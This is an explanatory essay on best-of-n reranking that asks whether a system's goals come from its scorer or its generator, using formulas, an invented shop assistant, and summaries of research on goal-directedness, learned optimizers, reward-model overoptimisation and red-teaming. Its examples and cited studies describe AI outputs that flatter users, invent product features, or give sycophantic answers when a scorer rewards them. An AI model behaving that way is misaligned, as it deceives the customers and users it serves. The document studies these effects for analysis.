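# Whether a reranked AI system's goals come from its scorer or its generator

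## What a reranked system is and what it means to ask whose goals it has

A reranked system is an AI system that drafts several answers to a request and returns one of them. The generator, usually a large language model, writes the candidates. The scorer, which may be another model or an ordinary program, gives each candidate a number. A selection rule then returns the candidate with the highest number to the user, who never sees the others. In the simplest version, best-of-n, the generator writes n candidates independently from the same prompt, and these form the candidate pool.

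The scorer and the generator often come from different developers with different aims, which raises the question of whose goals the finished system has. One view attributes the goals to the scorer, because it selects which draft to output, and the other attributes them to the generator, because it wrote every draft. The answer matters for predicting what the system will do and for choosing which part to repair when it misbehaves.

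Best-of-n suits this question because it keeps the generator and scorer separate. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for scorers, describes best-of-n as a way to use more computation when the system runs, and stresses that the generator's weights do not change. Removing the scorer therefore leaves the generator as it was, whereas reinforcement learning against the same scorer would change the weights, so the scorer's influence would persist after its removal.

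Scorers include unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code works), majority votes among the candidates, language models acting as judges, and reward models (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). A reward model is a neural network that learns from human comparisons. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the network to give that answer the higher score. Such comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Best-of-n uses even less information, because it depends only on which candidate scores highest and not on the margin. When several candidates tie for the top score, best-of-n is usually defined to pick one of them at random, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adopts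 this definition.

The number of candidates varies widely. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports an experiment on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through each question many times, using as much compute as 256 independent samples. A learned scoring model, which had no access to the correct answers, helped to select among the results, and the final score was 84.8%. Anthropic did not offer this method in the model it released at the time. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) applies best-of-n to robot control, with pool sizes that include 4 and 16. Its candidates are slightly perturbed copies of one action that the robot's controller learned by imitation, and its scorer is a model trained on pairs of such actions.

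### The shop's assistant

In an invented example, a shop uses a reranked system to answer customers' messages. Its generator writes four kinds of reply, and its scorer predicts the chance that a reply will lead to a sale. The scorer gives every reply of the same kind the same score.

| Kind of reply | Share of drafts | Of which formal | Of which casual | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60% | 48% | 12% | 1 (lowest) |
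| Flatters the customer | 30% | 24% | 6% | 2 |
| Recommends a dearer model | 9% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 3 |
| Invents a product feature | 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 (highest) |

The columns for tone give shares of all drafts. Within each kind, 80% of replies are formal and 20% casual, and tone has no effect on the score.

Suppose the generator drafts four replies to one message, three plain and one flattering, and the scorer picks the flattering one. Flattery is not the generator's most common kind of reply, making up less than a third of its output, and it is only third in the scorer's ranking.

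The scorer in this example may be accurate, since invented features may really increase sales. But the owner wanted something else, such as sales that follow from honest advice. That is the intended criterion, which differs from the one the scorer applies. Wahi works through a similar case with five possible outputs. The most common, at 50%, has the lowest score, and the rarest, at 0.5%, has the highest, although its true worth is only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. As n rises, the average true worth of the selected output increases from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the rare, overrated output becomes the usual selection.

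### Two views of the same machine

Few authors describe the dispute in terms of whose goals the system has, so the positions below are reconstructions, each stated briefly and in its strongest form.

The case for the scorer is that selection gives the system its direction. With the same generator, a different scorer can pick a different reply from the same pool. As n grows, the output concentrates on the highest-scoring replies, however rarely the generator would produce them unaided. In the robot experiment in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a single unselected action earned an average return (the task's own measure of success) of 755 on a task with a drawer. Selecting among 16 actions from the same source lowered the average to 530 when the scorer was trained on 500 pairs, and raised it to 898 when the scorer was perfect. On this view, if a shop selects its assistant's replies by predicted sales,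 the assistant pursues sales, and the generator only supplies the candidates.

The case for the generator is that the scorer never writes anything. It cannot add a sentence, merge two drafts or request a better one. If no draft in the pool invents a feature, the scorer cannot select one that does, even though it ranks invention highest, and a pool of four drafts contains no invention 96% of the time. A behaviour can be too rare to expect in any number of samples that someone would pay for, even though, as Wahi grants, a typical language model gives every permitted text of finite length some probability above zero. The score also may not measure most of what a customer reads in a reply, from its tone to its grasp of the question.

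Wahi writes that selection reaches only what the generator samples, yet it "can concentrate on a narrow exploit without changing the generator". Iyengar makes a similar point with probabilities. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that the pool contains one, multiplied by the chance that the scorer picks it if it is there. The product is zero if either factor is zero, which is a good reason to distrust any account that leaves out the generator or the scorer. But this does not settle which part the system's goals come from. That depends on what it takes for a goal to come from a part, and the literature on agency offers at least three answers.

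### Prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a thing when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. One begins with a guess at the goal, written as a utility function U that gives each outcome a value. Next one works out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice among k options, this means that the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × U), where β stands for competence. Then one finds the β that best forecasts the real behaviour, and asks how much better this forecast is than giving every option the same chance:

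MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log p_β(choice) + log k]

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG for the goal of getting cheese is 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If it always heads for the cheese, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for two options.

MEG ignores both the scale and the sign of the utility function, and both facts matter for reranked systems. Because scale is ignored, it makes no difference whether the shop counts sales in units or in dozens. Sign is ignored because β may be negative, so a system that reliably minimises a quantity scores as high as one that reliably maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that one could attach a minus sign to the score of any system that does worse than chance.

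In the shop's case, the prediction test is whether "it is trying to sell" predicts the assistant's replies better than another description, such as "it writes what this generator usually writes".

### Intervention

Assuming that a system has a goal can yield a correct prediction by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. In another of its examples, a mouse on ice goes right, where cheese usually lies. If the cheese is moved to the left and the mouse finds out, it goes left, and this change is the evidence that it went right for the cheese.

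The strict form of the test excludes many finished machines. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies produced by reinforcement learning also fail the test once training has ended. They count these systems as agents when the process that created them is included, since the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room.

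The same reasoning applies to the shop's assistant. Suppose customers grow tired of flattery and start to walk away from it. If the scorer's weights are frozen, it still ranks flattery above plain answers, and the generator still drafts as much of it. But if the shop refits the scorer to new sales records every month, the ranking and the replies will change, while a generator bought from an outside company stays the same. In that case, the aim of selling belongs to the scorer together with its monthly refit.

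A similar but looser test is to replace one part by hand and record what happens to the output. This is easy to do in a reranked system. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) generated 16 candidates per prompt and used each of 20 reward models to select a winner. For any one generator, the differences between the 20 sets of winners therefore came from the scorers.

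Kenton and colleagues also discuss a design that closely resembles a reranked system. In actor-critic learning, one component (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) takes the action with the best estimate. Their method identifies two agents here: the critic, which aims for accuracy, and the actor, which aims to follow the critic's advice. Neither aims to get reward, but together they influence the world so as to obtain it, and that aim appears in a less detailed diagram that treats them as a single decision-maker. Similarly, the shop's scorer is a device for forecasting sales accurately, and the selection rule takes the largest number, but they pursue sales jointly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables one includes. Some goals may therefore not belong to any one component.

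### Structure

The remaining test concerns the system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an "optimizer" as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its algorithm and cannot be determined from its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Evan Hubinger later called the definition "very mechanistic" on the podcast AXRP (2021) and mentioned Dennett's approach as one of the alternatives.

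A best-of-n system seems to closely fit the definition of an optimizer as a system that searches a set of possibilities for those that score high on an explicit objective. The candidate pool is the set of possibilities, the score is the objective, and taking the maximum is the search. An engineer can locate the objective in the scorer, even if the scorer is a neural network whose workings nobody can fully describe. The scorer holds the objective that the whole system uses, but it is not an optimizer by itself under this definition because it does not search.

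Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about neural networks that might learn to run a search of their own, with an objective that no programmer specified. If the shop's generator did that, weighing possible replies by some standard before it wrote one, the assistant would contain two searches, and the scorer would choose only among the results of the generator's search. Nothing in the system's outer design would show that the generator was searching.

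Hubinger and colleagues also use the term "behavioral objective" for the objective that a system appears from its behaviour to optimise. They distinguish it from the objective that a learned optimizer uses in its search, so predicting a system's behaviour and examining its structure can lead to different answers about its goals. In a footnote, they say they are only assuming that search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

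### One system, conflicting verdicts

Adding numbers to the shop example shows the conflict. Suppose the assistant drafts six replies to each message. It sends a plain reply only when all six drafts are plain, which happens 4.7% of the time (0.6⁶). The same kind of calculation gives 48% for flattery, 41% for a more expensive model and 6% for an invented feature.

By the structure test, the system's objective is sales, because it searches six drafts for the one with the highest predicted sales. A swap supports the same conclusion. Reversing the scorer's ranking and changing nothing else raises the share of plain replies from 4.7% to 99.6%.

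Now take the prediction test, with the ranks 1 to 4 standing in for the utility of each kind of reply. The assistant's average is 2.48. Choosing among the four kinds with equal chances would give 2.50. MEG measures the advantage over exactly that kind of even choice, and so it comes out at practically zero. By this measure an assistant that selects every reply for its sales value is no more directed at sales than a four-sided die. With a single draft and no selection at all, MEG is actually higher, at 0.44 nats out of a possible 1.39, but β is negative: the generator mostly writes what sells worst, so "it is trying not to sell" forecasts its replies rather well. (True sale probabilities in place of ranks would move the point at which MEG vanishes to a different n. They would not remove it.)

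The die causes the trouble. An even choice is a sensible baseline for a mouse with two ways to go, but the shop's generator does not offer the four kinds evenly, and the scorer has to work against a strong tilt towards plain answers. If we instead take the generator's own frequencies as the baseline and measure how well the sales score predicts the replies' departure from them, the score accounts for about five-sixths of that departure at six drafts. MacDermott and colleagues do not propose this change to the measure, but it shows that much of the dispute is about the baseline. People who say that the scorer supplies the goals are usually comparing the system with its generator alone, while those who credit the generator are comparing it with a system that could have produced anything.

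Letting the test search for the best-fitting goal does not solve the problem, because that goal may not be the system's true one. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal region. As they widened the region from one square to four, MEG for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent that cared only about those. Similarly, the shop's assistant with six drafts would look as if it especially favoured flattery and more expensive models, a goal that neither its generator nor its scorer has. Some utility function always fits a system's own outputs perfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues see little insight in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. They suggest that interventions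 could separate true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after conditions change.

That suggestion gives us a workable definition of a reranked system's effective objective as the criterion that best predicts both what the system outputs and how its output changes when someone changes its parts. The structure test is still useful for knowing where to look, but it isn't part of the definition because its result is the same for two drafts as for ten thousand. It therefore can't detect a balance that shifts with the number of drafts, n.

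The definition also allows different answers for different aspects of the same reply. If the shop's assistant generates a thousand drafts per message, nearly every pool will contain a draft with an invented feature. The scorer's ranking then predicts the kind of reply almost perfectly, and a new ranking would change it. Four replies in five will still be formal, as with a single draft. Predicting the tone requires knowing the generator, and changing the tone without changing the scorer requires replacing the generator or giving it different instructions.

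## What picking the best of n does to the generator's distribution

A larger candidate pool changes the kind of reply the shop's assistant sends but not its tone, and one formula explains why. The formula uses only two facts about an output: how often the generator writes it, and how it ranks among the other outputs the generator might have written for the same prompt.

### The formula

The score quantile, Q, represents an output's ranking. It is the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than that output. An output with Q = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the generator's outputs.

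Suppose for now that the generator has so many possible outputs that no two drafts ever coincide or tie. Best-of-n returns a particular output when one of the n drafts is that output and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n drafts could be the winner, and each of the others scores lower with probability Q. Therefore

new probability = n × Q^(n−1) × old probability

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, state this result and compare it with the usual training methods, most of which also aim at a reweighted version of the original distribution. With four drafts, an output at the generator's median (Q = 0.5) becomes half as likely, one at Q = 0.9 becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the very best become four times as likely. Outputs below Q = 0.63 become less likely. With 100 drafts that threshold rises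 to 0.95, so selection makes about 95% of the generator's ordinary output rarer.

Real scorers often give several outputs the same score, as the shop's does. For that case there is an exact formula in Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*:

new probability = (share scoring no higher)^n − (share scoring lower)^n

The first term is the chance that no draft ranks above the kind of output in question, and subtracting the second removes the cases where every draft ranks below it. In the shop, 90% of drafts rank no higher than flattery and 60% rank below it, so with four drafts the assistant flatters with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴, or 53%. The scorer gives formal and casual replies of the same kind equal scores, so selection changes their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the generator's mix of tones within each kind unchanged.

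| Drafts per message | Plain answer | Flatters the customer | Recommends a dearer model | Invents a product feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 52.7% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% |
| 69 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.6% | 63.4% |

The scorer is the same in every row, but the assistant's most common kind of reply changes three times as the number of drafts increases. Plain answers are most common with one draft, flattery with two to six, recommendations of a more expensive model with seven to 68, and invented features with 69 or more. A kind of reply that the scorer ranks in the middle becomes more common at first, because it beats lower-ranked kinds, and then less common as it loses to higher-ranked ones. Flattery peaks at four drafts, and recommendations of a more expensive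 model peak at 25, when they make up 71% of replies. Testing the assistant with one number of drafts is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with another, even if the generator and scorer stay the same.

The last column also gives a rule of thumb. If a trait appears in a share p of drafts and the scorer ranks it above everything else, the system shows it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This probability passes one half when n is about 0.7/p and reaches 63% when n is about 1/p, so the system needs on the order of 1/p drafts to show the trait often. A habit that appears in one draft in 10,000 would need nearly 7,000 drafts per reply to appear in half of all replies. With 16 drafts per reply, it would appear in 0.16% of replies.

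### How the two parts combine

Taking logarithms of the formula without ties turns the product into a sum:

log new probability = log old probability + (n − 1) × log Q + log n

The last term is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which outputs the system favours. The other two terms are the generator's log probability, with a weight of 1, and the log quantile, with a weight of n − 1. We can't conclude from these weights alone that the generator and scorer count equally with two drafts, or that the scorer dominates with more.

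Picking the best of n reweights the generator's probabilities, which can differ greatly between replies. Suppose the generator writes reply B twenty times as often as reply A, but the scorer ranks A higher. If A is at the 0.99 quantile of the scorer's ranking and B is at 0.5, the system returns A more often than B with six or more drafts. If B is at 0.9 instead, this takes 33 drafts. If A is at 0.999 and B at 0.99, it takes more than 330. The logarithm of the quantile Q is steep at the bottom of the ranking and nearly flat at the top, so a few drafts are enough to remove bad outputs, but choosing among the good ones takes many more. With fewer drafts, which good output the user sees depends largely on how often the generator writes each one.

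The same expression can also be derived from the objective used in training with human feedback, which is usually to maximise a model's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. The optimal solution multiplies each output's old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n solves this problem when the reward is log Q and β is 1/(n − 1), which makes the multiplier Q^(n−1). Ties add a correction of at most (log n)/(n − 1) to the reward.

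The more drafts the scorer picks from, the less closely the system is constrained to its generator's distribution. The penalty factor is 1 with two drafts, 0.33 with four, 0.067 with 16 and about 0.01 with 100. Reranking twice with the same scorer multiplies the pool sizes, so picking the best of four outputs that were each already the best of four gives the same distribution as picking the best of 16.

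Sessa and colleagues wanted the equivalence so that they could train a model whose single drafts resemble best-of-n winners. If such training worked perfectly, a machine with a scorer and a machine without one would produce the same outputs equally often, and one could tell them apart only by swapping the scorer.

### A ranking, in the generator's own units

The score enters the formula only through Q, which depends on the order of the scores and not on the gaps between them. If the shop's scorer predicts a sale in 9% of cases after the assistant recommends a more expensive model, the assistant will invent features equally often whether the scorer predicts 9.1% or 90% after an invented feature. If the shop owner subtracts a small penalty from the score of every invention, the penalty therefore changes nothing until it is large enough to push invention below another kind of reply.

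This is specific to taking the maximum. *Soft* best-of-n also draws n candidates, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β now sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. With β = 10, a draft that scores 0.60 beats one that scores 0.50 by odds of 2.7 to 1, and a draft that scores 0.95 beats it by 90 to 1. Best-of-n picks the higher-scoring draft every time in both cases. As *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes, soft best-of-n returns an ordinary draft from the generator at β = 0 and approaches best-of-n as β grows without limit.

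If best-of-n depends only on how the scorer orders outputs, a measure of the scorer's accuracy should depend only on order too. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this argument against measuring accuracy by the squared difference between predicted and true reward, which a change of scale can make arbitrarily large without changing the order. They propose instead to measure how often the scorer orders two typical outputs from the generator differently from the true ranking. They prove that if the scorer does well on this measure and n is chosen suitably, best-of-n is as good as any method that can only sample from the generator and consult the scorer. They also find that too large an n can do harm.

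The quantile Q also complicates dividing the credit between scorer and generator. Q compares an output with the generator's other outputs, so the "scorer's term" in the formula already depends on the generator. A reply that scores 7 out of 10 may be at the 0.95 quantile of a weak generator's drafts, and selecting the best of 16 drafts then makes it 7.4 times as likely. Among a strong generator's drafts, the same reply with the same score may be at the 0.30 quantile, and the same selection almost eliminates it. Best-of-n selection therefore favors replies that score high relative to the generator's other drafts, whatever their absolute score.

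### How far selection moves the output

The KL divergence puts a number on the total movement. Under best-of-n, without ties, the average of log Q over the selected outputs is −1/n. Putting this into the logarithmic formula gives

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The win rate is the chance that the selected output scores higher than one fresh draft from the generator. Among the n candidates and the fresh draft, each of the n + 1 outputs has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest. The selected output loses only if the fresh draft scores highest, so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

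| Drafts | Win rate | KL divergence without ties (nats) | KL divergence in the shop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 4.60 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had for years quoted as exact for language models, is only an upper limit, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In their simplest example, the generator has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers one of them. The most the system can do is return the preferred output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The shop shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Its divergence can never exceed log 100, or 4.61 nats, which is the divergence of an assistant that always invents features. The formula is close to exact when every output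 is very improbable, as with long texts, and n is not enormous. The win rate of n/(n + 1) is also an upper limit in general.

These changes are small compared with the variety of replies a generator can produce. If a generator can write a million different replies to a message, all equally likely and each with a different score, selecting the best of 16 drafts leaves the output as varied as an even choice among about 160,000 replies. Selecting the best of 1,000 leaves it as varied as an even choice among about 2,700, even though the selected reply outscores a single new draft 99.9% of the time. Someone could cite that win rate to credit the scorer with the system's goals, or the remaining variety to credit the generator, because both are properties of the same distribution.

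Best-of-n also achieves its win rate with close to the smallest possible KL divergence from the generator. Gui and colleagues worked out the distribution with the highest win rate for any given KL divergence. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below that optimum at n = 2, where the gap is largest, and the gap is smaller for bigger pools. They therefore expect selection to leave traits unrelated to the score mostly unchanged, and in a dialogue experiment with eight drafts, average reply length did change little. But they warn that two systems at the same KL divergence can behave in radically different ways. Among the trained models they compared, reply length varied greatly without a matching difference in estimated divergence. A figure of 1.84 nats measures how much the output distribution has moved, but it can't be used to tell whether the change was in tone, length or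 honesty.

### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Separately, picking the best of n drafts can make any given output at most n times as likely as it is in a single draft. An output can win only if it is among the drafts, and the probability that n drafts include it is at most n times its probability in one draft. The same limit holds for any class of outputs, such as all replies with an invented feature. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the multiplier never exceeds n even when there are ties. The argument about the drafts doesn't depend on the scorer, so the limit holds even if the scorer makes gross errors or was designed to cause harm.

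In the shop, while invention is rare, picking the best of n drafts makes it almost n times as likely, which is the limit. It becomes 3.9 times as likely with four drafts and 14.9 times as likely with 16. With 100 drafts it becomes only 63 times as likely, because many pools then contain more than one invention and only one draft can be chosen.

Jessica Taylor based a proposal for safer AI on a similar limit. Her *quantilizer* ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q of some base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% has an expected cost of at most ten times that of the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1% at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't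 know what the cost is, as long as it is never negative. Best-of-n with ten drafts has the same guarantee as the top-10% quantilizer, for the same reason.

A top-10% quantilizer makes every output in the top tenth exactly ten times as likely and drops the rest, so its average output is at the 0.95 quantile. Best-of-10 multiplies an output's probability by an amount that rises gradually with its score and reaches the same factor of ten only at the very top. It returns something from outside the top tenth 35% of the time, and its average output is at the 0.91 quantile. Taylor proved that no strategy does better than a quantilizer for a given limit on cost. But the quantilizer moves further from the base distribution, by 2.30 nats compared with 1.40 for best-of-10.

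The limit offers more protection when the generator rarely produces the bad behaviour. If it writes something disastrous once in a million drafts, best-of-100 does so at most once in 10,000 replies, which may still be too often for a shop that sends a million messages a year. If the behaviour appears in 1% of drafts, the limit offers no protection, because 100 times 1% is 100%. The limit is also weaker over repeated choices. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and one way this can happen with best-of-n is that the factors multiply across turns. If the assistant picks the best of four drafts at each of ten turns, each reply can become up to four times as likely, but a particular conversation can become up to 4¹⁰ times as likely, or about a million times.

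### What the generator's ordinary output reveals

The same multipliers determine how much one can learn about a reranked system by sampling only its generator. Schweisthal and colleagues studied this with 3,973 school-level maths problems from a collection called GSM8K. For each problem, they took one answer from a generator, noted whether it was right, and weighted that result by the multiplier for the answer's rank to estimate how accurate best-of-n would be. Answers near the top of the ranking get a lot of weight, and the others get almost none. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would carry the same information.

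With a single draft, all 3,973 answers count equally. For best-of-256, the effective sample size was only about 25. Doubling the pool to 512 drafts cut it to roughly 10, and 99.5% of the problems then carried no weight at all. The formula without ties predicts a similar drop, to 3,973 × (2n − 1)/n², which is 31 at n = 256. The measured figure is lower mainly because the researchers had to estimate each answer's rank from only 511 others.

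An auditor who reads four thousand ordinary drafts therefore learns about as much about the best-of-256 system as they would from 25 of its own answers. Although the generator writes every answer, at large n the system's typical output is something the generator seldom writes. This counts against treating the generator as the natural place to look for the system's character. When the system picks from only four drafts, the same formula gives an effective sample size of more than 1,700, so the generator's everyday behaviour remains good evidence.

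### How far one trait shifts

The shop's four kinds of reply are discrete, but many traits come in degrees, such as length or politeness. For these a simple approximation separates the influences. Suppose that over the generator's drafts for one prompt the score and the trait are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average of the trait rises or falls in a straight line with the score. If their correlation is ρ, a draft that scores one standard deviation above average will on average lie ρ standard deviations above average in the trait. The winner of n drafts scores about e(n) standard deviations above average, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal numbers. Hence

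expected shift in the trait = ρ × σ × e(n)

where σ is the generator's spread, that is, the standard deviation of the trait among its drafts. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a calculation of this type for normally distributed outputs, together with the fact that e(n) is at most √(2 log n).

The balance between scorer and generator depends on these three quantities. The correlation measures how closely the scorer's ratings track the trait, whether directly or by accident. The spread measures how much the trait varies across the generator's drafts. If either is zero, picking from more drafts will not change the trait on average. The remaining factor, e(n), grows very slowly. It is 1.03 for four drafts, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so going from four drafts to 16 increases it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

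Suppose the shop's replies average 120 words with a standard deviation of 40, and that length has a correlation of 0.3 with the score. Picking the best of four drafts then lengthens the average reply by 12 words, the best of 16 by 21 words, and the best of 100 by 30 words. If the generator's standard deviation were twice as large, picking from four drafts would add 25 words, an increase that would take about 30 drafts with the original generator. Switching to a generator whose replies average 200 words would add 80 words before any selection. Getting the same increase by selecting from the old generator would take more than ten billion drafts.

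The correlation has to hold among drafts for the same prompt, since only those drafts compete with each other. Long replies may score higher across many prompts only because easy prompts invite long replies, in which case picking the highest-scoring draft would not make replies longer.

### Where the normal approximation fails

Assuming that the scores are normally distributed is harmless. Only their ranking affects which output the system picks, and any scores without ties can be transformed to fit a normal distribution without changing their order. The result does depend on the assumption that the trait is linearly related to the score, which tends to fail at the top of the ranking, where the output picked from a large pool usually lies.

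The shop example is a hard test for the approximation because each trait is either present or absent and the scores have only four levels. With the ranks 1 to 4 as scores, the approximation predicts that picking the best of four drafts will produce flattery in 52% of replies and invention in 4.7%. The true figures are 53% and 3.9%. With 100 drafts, it predicts 83% flattery and 10% invention, but the true rate of flattery is close to zero and that of invention is 63%. Flattery is associated with a high score among ordinary drafts, most of which are plain, but not among the best drafts. The correlation mostly reflects the ordinary drafts, and a sample of four rarely includes any others.

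The straight line also implies that a trait must keep moving in one direction as n grows, because e(n) only increases. But measured accuracy sometimes rises and then falls. With one of the scorers that Schweisthal and colleagues tried, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the average score of the selected answer kept rising with n, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Yu and colleagues saw the same on GSM8K, where accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 drafts. The likely cause is that the scorer makes errors on rare, atypical answers.

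The approximation still helps explain why pools of equal size have such unequal effects. Schweisthal and colleagues combined three generators with two scorers and compared the accuracy of best-of-256 with that of a single draft. In all six combinations, e(n) is about 2.8. With the Skywork reward model, the gain was 23.7 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B, 15.9 for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-4B. With the OpenAssistant scorer, Gemma gained 4.2 points, while Llama lost 0.5 and Qwen lost 1.5. The gap between the scorers reflects how well each one's ranking tracks correctness. Spread probably explains much of the difference between generators under the same scorer, because a generator that gets nearly every answer right, or keeps making the same mistake, leaves even an excellent scorer little to choose between.

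## What changes when the scorer or the generator is swapped

In the maths experiment with three generators and two scorers, accuracy rose much more with some generators than with others when the Skywork scorer replaced the OpenAssistant one. But OpenAssistant and Skywork both wanted their scorers to favour good answers, so the swap changed how well the system pursued its aim, not the aim itself. To find out whether a system's goals come from its scorer or its generator, we need to swap between scorers that favour different things.

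### One generator, scorers with different preferences

An early experiment of this kind concerned sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, drew 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and selected the best of n replies for n from 1 to 32. They compared two scorers. The first was the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The second was the same model with the same weights, but every conversation it scored began with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed.

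The study measured whether the system judged an argument more kindly when the user claimed to like it, whether a user's hint changed its answer to a factual question, and whether it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The ordinary scorer consistently selected more sycophantic replies than the truth-prompted one. But it also made the system less likely to follow a wrong hint or repeat the user's mistake, compared with unselected drafts. So whether the ordinary scorer makes the system more sycophantic depends on the baseline.

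The team also prompted the same helpful-only model to write sycophantic replies, and drew 4,096 of them for each of 266 misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 was most inclined to believe, the ordinary scorer selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An oracle scorer, which always ranks a truthful reply above a sycophantic one, selected a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time.

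An oracle can return a sycophantic reply only if every draft is sycophantic. So for about a quarter of these misconceptions, none of the 4,096 drafts was truthful, and no scorer could have selected a truthful reply. For another quarter, even the ordinary scorer selected a truthful reply. In the remaining half, the result depended on the scorer. These shares are approximate, since Claude 2 judged which replies were truthful. The generator probably also influenced the half that depended on the scorer. When the ordinary scorer compared one polished sycophantic reply with one detailed truthful reply on the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic one higher only 45% of the time. A generator that writes mostly sycophantic drafts gives such a scorer many more chances to score one of them highest.

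*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an older Anthropic study, compared adding a scorer with changing the generator. In it, 324 crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say harmful things. The simplest chatbot was a language model with one example conversation in its prompt. Changing the generator by giving it fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made no discernible difference to how successful the attackers thought they had been. Another system kept the fourteen examples but drew 16 replies at each turn and showed the attacker the two that a scorer rated least harmful. This system was the hardest to attack at all three model sizes.

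Ganguli and colleagues add that the reranked system tended to be harmless by being evasive. A careful answer can also avoid harm, but the scorer can favour one only if the generator writes it. The study can't separate the effect of a larger generator from that of a larger scorer, because the researchers always paired models of the same size.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, made a much smaller change to a scorer. The reward models they studied turn a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers estimated the direction, C, in which h moves as a reply becomes, say, longer or more sycophantic. They then removed some of the weight that lies in that direction:

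new weights = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, moving h along C no longer affects the score, and the rest of the network is unchanged. The original and edited versions of one reward model selected from the same pools of 16, 64 and 256 candidates, written by Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. A separate judge model rated the edited version's selections as less wordy, less sycophantic and of comparable quality.

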